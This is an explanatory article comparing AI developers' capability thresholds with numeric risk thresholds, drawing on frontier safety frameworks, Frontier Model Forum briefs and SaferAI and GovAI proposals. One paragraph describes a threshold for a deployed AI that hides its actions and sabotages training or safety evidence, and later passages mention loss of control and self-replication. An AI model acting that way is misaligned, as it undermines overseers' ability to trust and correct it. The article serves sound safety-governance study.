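# Why AI developers rely on capability thresholds instead of numeric risk limits, and how risk management researchers answer them

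## What capability thresholds and risk thresholds are

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a biological weapon built with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system acting outside its developers' control. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and other companies have similar policies under other names.

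METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of them, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Others restrict what users can get out of the model, such as through refusals, filters and account monitoring. Nine of the twelve policies also describe conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

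A developer can set a threshold at something the model is able to do (a capability threshold) or at an amount of risk (a risk threshold).

### Two ways to draw the line

Risk, in this field, means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international standards. Under this definition, a small chance of a large harm can equal a large chance of a small one. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of one death both come to 0.01 expected deaths. Regulators who limit fatalities mostly avoid relying on one such average, and instead set limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity.

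A risk threshold is a numeric limit on the probability of a given severity of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that prevent "continued safe flight and landing", which should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. An engineer who can estimate a design's failure rate can check whether it meets the limit. Limits can also be verbal, such as a rule to proceed only if risk is "low", but regulators very rarely write them that way.

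A capability threshold is a predefined model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses when it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a close equivalent, which covers models that can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Neither company's threshold includes a probability that anyone will try this or an estimate of how many people might die.

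Both definitions depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. Developers choose different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its novel weapons threshold is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023.

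Developers run capability evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold. To evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic ran trials in which novices worked with the model's help, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

A third kind of threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators use these compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

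### From ability to harm

A model's capabilities do not cause harm by themselves. For a model's knowledge of biology to lead to deaths, someone has to want a weapon, get access to the model, get past its safeguards, follow its advice successfully in a laboratory, and release the result among people who lack adequate defences. A risk model describes such a path step by step and, where possible, assigns a probability or quantity to each step. Where data are scarce, these figures may have to come from expert elicitation, a structured method for obtaining probability estimates from specialists.

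A hypothetical example shows how much the other steps matter. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a model's help raises that chance to 1 in 1,000. If all of them get the help, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, so the model adds about one success every 11 years. If safeguards keep 90 of them from getting any help, the model adds about one success every 111 years. The added risk differs tenfold, even though the model's capability is the same in both cases and an evaluation without safeguards would give the same result. Halving the number of people who try would also halve the added risk.

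Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that would exist without it, which includes the risk from rival models. If a competitor already offers the same help without safeguards, people whom the first model refuses can switch to the competitor's model, so the first model's marginal risk may be close to zero even when the total risk is high.

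AI can also cause harm through malfunction, without a malicious user. Anthropic's threshold for this covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. The concern is sabotage. A model used inside an AI company could, deliberately or inadvertently, distort how the company trains later models or the evidence it uses to judge their safety, making a catastrophe more likely much later. This risk depends not only on the model's ability to act alone and undetected, but also on its access, its actual tendency to misbehave and the company's monitoring.

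This is why Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Capability does contribute to risk, since the same knowledge that helps a scientist design a drug can help a terrorist design a toxin. But the outcome also depends on how many attackers there are, how willing they are to act, and how well society has prepared. Developers do consider how a model could lead to harm when they choose their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm through those routes. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies doing this mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was.

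Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. One tool for this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

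### What companies promised in Seoul

Much of the shared vocabulary dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu, agreed to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". If they could not keep risks below those thresholds, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government's announcement. Four more companies joined later.

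Although "intolerable" suggests a limit on risk, the text let each company decide what kind of limit to set. A company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. It could therefore keep its promise in full without writing down a probability.

Governments at the same summit used the terms just as loosely. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", which were to include agreement on when model *capabilities* could pose severe risks. OpenAI's 2023 framework also used "risk thresholds" for levels of capability. Readers therefore have to check what quantity each threshold limits.

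Regulators have since moved closer to the capability approach. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities and lets them add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

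### Three kinds of number

Several frameworks contain figures, and it is easy to mistake any figure for a risk threshold.

Capability thresholds can include numbers, but those numbers don't measure the chance of harm. Some are scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed test. If a developer decided to add safeguards once a model answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, the 80% would be a share of questions, not a probability of harm. METR found that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely on benchmark numbers more than most other developers. Other capability thresholds include numbers that don't come from benchmarks. OpenAI has a threshold for AI self-improvement that a model reaches when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That threshold is precise, but it doesn't specify how likely a disaster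 would be at that speed.

Some developers give numbers for severity alone. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI has used more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a confidential draft of proposals for the US Congress, chose more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These figures define which outcomes count as disasters, but they aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, because any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. A company with only a severity figure has not stated whether it would accept a chance of one in ten or one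 in a billion.

A full risk threshold specifies both a likelihood and a severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template for AI in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Another version might cap the yearly chance of an event that kills over 1,000 people. The template needs values for X and Y, which developers have not set.

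An estimate of risk can't replace a risk threshold either. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it announced regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but a company can publish estimates every few months without ever naming the figure at which it would stop.

### How many developers have set a risk threshold

At least twelve companies have safety frameworks, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's list from a month later also has twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Nine of them, all but Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, use capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls capability thresholds the most common type and attributes the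 preference for them to how hard AI risk is to estimate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies against 65 criteria and found that none had set a full risk threshold. The graders looked for each company's risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation accepts, which can be a number, a phrase, or implicit in what the company chooses to release. No company expressed its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining a tolerance at all. The percentages should be treated with some care, because the graders work or worked at SaferAI, a group that argues for importing risk management from older industries, and they used a standard that SaferAI researchers helped to write. The finding that no company had written down a probability depends much less on the marking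 scheme.

Google DeepMind's wording perhaps came closest to a risk threshold. Its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the company gave no figure for either.

Several companies have revised their frameworks since that review. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its thresholds still describe what AI systems can do or how people use them, and do not specify a probability of harm. Anthropic does not put a number on severity either. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions that contain specific figures in separate documents. However, it now promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and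 to explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk.

The evidence from 2026 is more limited for the other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, which "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Those thresholds could equally be benchmark scores or probabilities, so the phrase doesn't show whether the earlier count of zero out of twelve still holds.

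## The developers' case for capability thresholds

Developers have explained their preference for capability thresholds most fully through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a February 2025 brief, the Forum compared the kinds of threshold a developer could use and called capability thresholds an "effective compromise".

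Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A developer can easily check a compute threshold, because it knows how much computation it used to train a model. But computation is a poor guide to danger, since some small models may have harmful abilities and some large ones may have none. A risk threshold is most directly connected to harm, but a developer can apply one only if it can estimate the risk. The Forum argues that developers can test abilities more easily than they can estimate risk, and that abilities are a better guide to danger than computation.

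### Why the Forum considers risk too hard to estimate

The Forum mainly compares frontier AI with aviation, where regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure. It argues that regulators can do this because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. It says such limits are hard to set for frontier AI because historical data is lacking, failures may be unlike any seen before, and it is difficult to model how the technology and society affect each other.

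The lack of data is a serious problem when estimating the risk of rare disasters. If AI had contributed to no mass-casualty attack in three years, a statistician could conclude from that record alone, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one attack a year. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one attack in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years without an attack. Aviation engineers have millions of flights to learn from, and they can test parts separately until they break. AI developers have no such record for pandemics, so they have to rely on risk models.

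Risk models include only the paths to harm that somebody has thought of, so their estimates leave out the risk from unforeseen kinds of failure. They also require figures that developers cannot reliably obtain, such as how many people want to build a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) adds the problem of deliberate attackers. Aviation's methods mostly deal with unintentional failures, such as metal fatigue, while AI safety frameworks concentrate more on misuse. An attacker who meets a filter can look for a way around it, so a failure rate that a developer measured last year may be wrong this year. The Forum also points out that frontier AI, unlike a nuclear plant, has no single use, and that developers have to prepare for models that do not exist yet.

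The same report calls risk quantification "nascent". Most estimates of frontier AI risk are qualitative, and the numerical ones are often based on expert opinion instead of past events. The Forum accepts that estimates exist but doubts that they are reliable enough to base a limit on.

Its other objection is about values. In February 2025 it wrote that setting risk thresholds would require difficult discussions about normative trade-offs, which should involve parties from across the industry and beyond. In June it added that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs needs public discussion and suitable governance, and that developers should be open about their own thresholds in the meantime. This is a reason for companies not to set numeric risk limits on their own, but it is a weaker argument for capability thresholds, because a company that releases a model under a capability threshold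 has also accepted some level of risk on the public's behalf.

In a February brief, the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, conceded that risk thresholds would be the more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available". It also accepted that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a system after release. The Forum therefore accepts risk thresholds in principle but objects to using them now. However, the brief sets no standard for what counts as robust, so a developer could agree with the Forum's position and never switch to risk thresholds.

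### A trigger for a closer look

Much of this case depends on what developers want a capability threshold to do. The June report describes two thresholds. A model crosses the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. The developer then uses the second to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

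A rough proxy may be good enough for deciding whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold for biological risk that all six members had adopted with slight variations. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum advised developers to use the threshold mainly to decide whether they need further assessment or further safeguards. Information alone may not be enough to build a weapon, so the threshold may trip too early. The developer would then run tests and add safeguards that it did not strictly need, which is a fairly minor mistake. The brief acknowledges that "significant" help is ambiguous and leaves developers to use their own judgement.

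The second step is harder to defend in this way. Whether a safeguarded model is safe enough depends on the residual risk, which a test of the model's abilities can't measure. The Forum's examples of how its members decide all use words rather than numbers. OpenAI considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they effectively reduce potential harms. The difficulty of estimating risk may explain why no number appears at this step, but capability thresholds only postpone that difficulty until after the safeguards are in place.

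### What the companies have written about probability

Of the individual companies, Microsoft explains most plainly why it prefers qualitative thresholds to numeric limits. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which quotes its framework, Microsoft relies on "qualitative capability thresholds" because they offer flexibility across models and contexts while the understanding of AI risk assessment is still developing. Microsoft uses the thresholds to sort a model's abilities into low, medium, high and critical risk. These levels describe how capable the model is, and Microsoft attaches no probability to them. In biology, for example, a model is at the medium level if it gives some help to someone with a relevant doctorate in developing a known threat.

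Anthropic's reasons concern testing more than risk estimation. In October 2024 the company stopped naming in advance the tests that would show whether a model had reached a threshold. It said that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the next threshold, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the margin's size. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic still writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show whether a model has reached a threshold.

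A company that can't say precisely how far a model is from a dangerous ability will struggle even more to estimate the probability of harm, which also depends on other quantities. But this uncertainty also counts against capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in November 2025 that Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons-related abilities. Anthropic instead kept a list of specific abilities of concern, which it shared only with selected organisations.

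Anthropic now assesses risk in its regular Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether each report's analysis is adequate. This allows them to weigh evidence that no one foresaw when the policy was written, but readers can't tell beforehand which result would stop a release.

OpenAI comes closest to having the parts of a risk threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the numeric definition of severe harm described earlier, which the company set high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI uses this definition and four other criteria to decide which capabilities to track. There must be a plausible path to the harm, the harm must be impossible at present without frontier AI, it must be immediate or beyond remedy, and OpenAI must be able to measure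 the capability with tests that correspond closely to the potential for harm.

OpenAI considers likelihood later in the process, and in words rather than numbers. It writes that it evaluates how likely severe harm is under the actual conditions of release, taking its safeguards into account. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the decision. OpenAI's framework counts thousands of deaths as severe harm but doesn't state what probability of those deaths would be too high.

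If a company tracks only abilities it can measure, it will pay less attention to some severe risks because they are hard to test. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a group it tracks less closely, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and partly because it expected nuclear weapons to be difficult to build without scarce materials and equipment.

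OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes it harder to explain the lack of a numeric risk limit by ignorance alone. The company published it on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Yet it describes its risk tiers mostly by what a model can do, and its account of how it accepts residual risk mentions the "scale and probability of harm" without giving an acceptable probability.

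One reasonable defence of this is that an estimate can be useful for a decision without being precise enough to settle it. Suppose a company's experts put the yearly chance of a disastrous attack somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100. If the limit were one in 1,000, the company couldn't tell whether the risk exceeded it, because the limit falls inside that range. The estimate could still show which step of the attack matters most and where a safeguard would help. None of the developers' documents sets out this defence in full, but it fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice better than the simpler claim that they can't estimate risk at all.

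Google DeepMind has also made its risk judgements more explicit while still basing its thresholds on capabilities. When it updated its framework in September 2025, the company described a fuller assessment process that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, a further set of levels in some domains. Amazon also describes its thresholds as capabilities that could cause severe public safety risks, and applies safeguards when tests show that a model has them.

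### Meta's outcomes and xAI's percentages

Two companies had taken different approaches by late 2025. Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes, then wrote threat scenarios that could produce each one, and then identified the abilities each scenario would need. In one outcome, people with low or moderate skill gain access to known biological and chemical weapons of medium impact. In a scenario leading to it, small groups of these people become able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently.

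Meta then assessed how much a model contributes to the scenario. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the three levels, Meta may release a model that gives no significant uplift. It holds back a model that gives significant uplift but can't yet "uniquely enable" a complete scenario. If a model can uniquely enable at least one scenario, Meta stops development unless it can mitigate the danger.

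The Frontier Model Forum regards this approach as a possible link between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. It makes the reasoning from ability to harm easier to follow, and it takes the setting into account, since the same model may be more dangerous if anyone can download it. But a scenario that a model makes possible may still be very unlikely. Meta's levels depend on whether a model is necessary for the disaster, not on how many attempts are expected. The Forum's biosafety brief adds that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to write and test.

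xAI, which is not among the Forum's six members, used actual numbers. In its August 2025 framework, it aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also set a limit of less than 1 in 2 for dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies. Both are easy to check, and the first is closer to a limit on how often safeguards fail than to a capability threshold.

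Neither is a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose an attacker rephrases one forbidden question 20 times, and the model has an independent 1 in 20 chance of answering each time. The attacker has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The danger depends on what the answer contains and what the attacker can do with it. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not connected its percentages to any particular threat scenario, or said which safeguards would change if the model exceeded them. A developer can therefore commit to a number for something it can measure, as xAI did, but this does not solve the problem of estimating risk.

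### If a model can do X, put Y in place

Capability thresholds would have a practical appeal even if risk were easy to estimate, because they fit into a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, gave the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay the model if preparing them takes more time.

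Anthropic built its first policy on this principle. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its judgement about acceptable risk was therefore built into the pairing of capability levels with safeguards, so staff who applied the policy did not need to estimate the risk again for every model.

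Engineers can work from a capability threshold because it is tied to specific safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology needs a specified standard of security, along with protections against misuse before outside release. Given only a limit of one catastrophe in a million years, engineers could not decide whether to build a better filter or a more secure data centre until they had worked out how much each would affect the total risk.

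In February 2026, Anthropic cited its own experience as evidence. It had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function", meaning staff would have to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. To meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers to block dangerous material. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account of its success, but the classifiers exist, and the policy had called for such protection before the models needed it.

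Another argument for capability thresholds, made in the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report, is that a concrete trigger helps developers avoid both spending on safeguards too early and adding them too late. This is especially useful for a danger that has not yet appeared. For example, a company can decide in advance what it will do about a model that designs new pathogens, even if it doesn't know when such a model will arrive.

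The if-then form may also help people agree on policy when their estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2023 essay, *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that people who did not share his estimates should still support policies of this kind. Suppose one adviser thinks a model that helps novices make pathogens has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. They will disagree about whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but they might well agree that the company should filter questions about pathogens once the model can answer them usefully.

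That agreement depends on how burdensome Y is. The second adviser can accept a filter as an inexpensive precaution, but has little reason to accept a halt to development for a danger that looks so remote. Anthropic's record is consistent with this: the company could put its May 2025 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but it warned that the measures for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A shared trigger is therefore most useful for early safeguards that are not too burdensome. For the most demanding measures, people would have to settle some of their disagreement about how likely the danger is.

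### The trigger in use

OpenAI applied its highest capability threshold, Critical, for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards.

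This didn't require anyone to agree on the probability of a disastrous cyberattack. OpenAI could also act before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold. The OpenAI governance framework describes this as a deliberate practice, in which the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Being equally cautious with a risk threshold could be much harder, because a company would have to compare the limit with its highest estimate of the risk. Where data are scarce, that estimate may exceed any sensible limit, whatever safeguards the company adds.

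The threshold worked as a warning, but OpenAI had not finished specifying the safeguards engineers would need to build at the highest level, Critical. If a model reached Critical cybersecurity ability, the company's April 2025 framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 18 August 2026, between the two announcements about Astra, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

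Anthropic has made its rules less specific over time. Its first policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, partly to have some threshold in place while the company learned more about the threat. By October 2024 it had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic has also found that capability thresholds can be ambiguous in practice.

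The 2026 policy keeps detailed commitments for safeguards that already exist, including classifiers, access controls and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. For more advanced abilities, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the danger is contained, without specifying how. This may well be wiser than a list that turns out to be wrong, but it makes it less clear beforehand what to look for and what to build, and having everyone know those things was much of the appeal of the if-then rule.

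### Stated reasons and attributed reasons

Outsiders sometimes suggest that developers also avoid numeric limits because a written probability of mass death could create legal liability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, does not mention liability in its February 2025 brief on thresholds or its June technical report. The motive could still be real, since companies seldom publish their lawyers' advice.

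The table groups the reasons by who gave them. Karnofsky's argument about agreement has its own label because he made it before he worked for a developer. The argument from competition would apply to any fixed standard that one company keeps while its rivals do not, whether that standard is a strict capability threshold or a numeric limit.

| Reason | Who gave it, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
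| AI lacks historical data, may fail in new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model | Frontier Model Forum, February 2025 | Stated by the trade body |
| Deliberate attackers make AI different from industries that mostly manage accidents | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Stated by the trade body |
| Developers can measure abilities more easily than risk | Frontier Model Forum, February 2025; Frontier Model Forum, May 2025 | Stated by the trade body |
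| Qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while risk assessment is still developing | Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, December 2025 | Stated by a developer |
| If-then rules push a company to build safeguards in time | Anthropic, February 2026; Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Stated by a developer and the trade body |
| People who disagree about the odds can agree on a trigger | Karnofsky, 2023, quoted under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* | Stated by a supporter who later joined a developer |
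| Acceptable trade-offs are for wider society to settle | Frontier Model Forum, February 2025; Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Stated by the trade body |
| A fixed standard could hold back careful companies while rivals continue | Anthropic, 2026; Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Stated by a developer and the trade body |
| A written probability could create legal liability | Commentators outside the companies | Only attributed by outsiders |

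## The researchers' case for stating a risk threshold first

Developers argue that AI risk is too hard to estimate, so they set limits on abilities instead. Two groups of researchers accept much of this argument but still want companies to write down a risk threshold. Both groups would keep capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that decision to work out which abilities should trigger safeguards and how good the safeguards have to be.

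The groups disagree about how far the number should determine decisions. Researchers at SaferAI would make it binding, so a developer who couldn't stay below it would have to stop. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in their 2024 GovAI paper, would use it to inform decisions but not to settle them.

### The tolerance companies already have

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers already have a risk tolerance, which they set implicitly when they choose their safeguards. Most outsiders can't work out what that tolerance is. The SaferAI researchers want developers to state it so that other people can examine it.

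Suppose two employees disagree about whether to release a model that helps novices with pathogens, given its current filters. One opposes release because she puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 5%. Her colleague may think that estimate is far too high, in which case they disagree about facts and better evidence could help. Or he may accept the 5% but think the model's benefits justify the risk. No capability evaluation could settle that second dispute, because they already agree about what the model can do. If the company's framework lists only the ability and the filters, readers can't tell which dispute the company had or how it ended.

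### From a tolerance to paired thresholds

Campos and colleagues would ideally express risk tolerance as a probability and a severity per year, such as a given chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a numeric probability for a described scenario. They give the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% figure only illustrates the format. As a real limit, it would allow roughly one such attack per decade.

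The developer then builds a risk model and uses it to derive two kinds of measurable threshold, one for a sign of danger, usually a capability, and one for how well the safeguards work. The researchers call the two measures "key risk indicators" and "key control indicators". If a model reaches the capability threshold, its safeguards must reach the paired safeguard threshold. If they can't, the developer pauses development until they can.

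In this scheme, fixing any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. A developer could in principle respond to a more capable model by building better safeguards. But the SaferAI researchers write that few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks, so developers often have to treat the safeguards as fixed and limit the model's capabilities instead.

The researchers borrow the pairing of capabilities with safeguards from Karnofsky's if-then commitments. SaferAI adds a reason for each pair, which is that the safeguards keep risk within a stated tolerance. A critic who thinks the promised safeguards are too weak can then ask for the calculation showing that they keep the risk low enough. An ordinary if-then rule gives the critic no agreed standard to appeal to.

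Somebody still has to connect a test score to a real-world risk. The SaferAI researchers suggest expert elicitation, such as a Delphi survey, in which specialists give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Researchers could ask the specialists which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks would correspond to a real-world risk, unlike an ordinary score on a set of virology questions.

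The paper gives one fictional pair of thresholds. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain "security level 3" against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The researchers concede in a footnote that establishing such links between capabilities and risks "remains challenging" with current methods. The Frontier Model Forum says something similar about risk estimation, but it would wait for better methods, while SaferAI would state the tolerance now and improve the estimates over time.

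The scheme has a more serious gap for loss of control. Once a model is capable enough to cause harm on its own, SaferAI wants developers to provide positive evidence that it won't, and to set measurable thresholds for that evidence. The researchers acknowledge that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance of this for large language models. A developer that followed the rule strictly would therefore have to halt once its model reached that level of capability. Some readers will think that is the right result, but a company would probably notice this consequence before adopting the rule.

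Two features would make the system easier to run. A developer can treat its risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among different risks, for example by allowing more risk from cyberattacks if it mainly wants to build a coding model. It can also build the risk models, choose the thresholds and forecast which of them the new model will cross before the final training run, leaving mainly the measurements and a search for unexpected dangers until later. The researchers think starting early would also protect the analysis from release-date pressure.

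### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Its experts estimate that people make 20 serious attempts a year, and that they use the model in half of them. Without safeguards, the model raises the chance of success in each of those 10 attempts by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The added risk is then:

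*attempts using the model × added chance of success × share of added successes that safeguards fail to stop*

With no safeguards, this comes to 10 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one per century. (With numbers this small, the expected number of attacks is almost the same as the chance of at least one.) The company's limit is 0.0001 a year, so the risk is 100 times the limit. If safeguards stop 99% of the added successes, the result is 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which equals the limit.

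The same formula gives the capability trigger. Without safeguards, the company reaches its limit when the model adds 0.00001 (0.0001 ÷ 10), or 0.001 percentage points, to the chance of success. A model that helps less than this needs no safeguards against this kind of attack. Above that point, the required safeguards depend on how much the model helps.

| Rise in each attempt's chance of success | Added attacks per year without safeguards | Share of added successes that safeguards must stop |
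|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

If the best available safeguards stop only 95% of added successes, the company can release a model that, without safeguards, would raise the chance of success by up to 0.02 percentage points. It would have to delay releasing the model in the example until better safeguards were available.

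Suppose the company had never set a tolerance and released that model anyway with the 95% safeguards. It would have accepted an added risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, even if no one had calculated or chosen that figure. In this sense, SaferAI is right that companies already have a tolerance. But the figure also depends on the 20 attempts. If there were really 200, with half of them still using the model, the same release would carry a risk of 1 in 200. A capability threshold therefore implies a particular tolerance only in combination with the safeguards and with facts about attackers that the company may not know.

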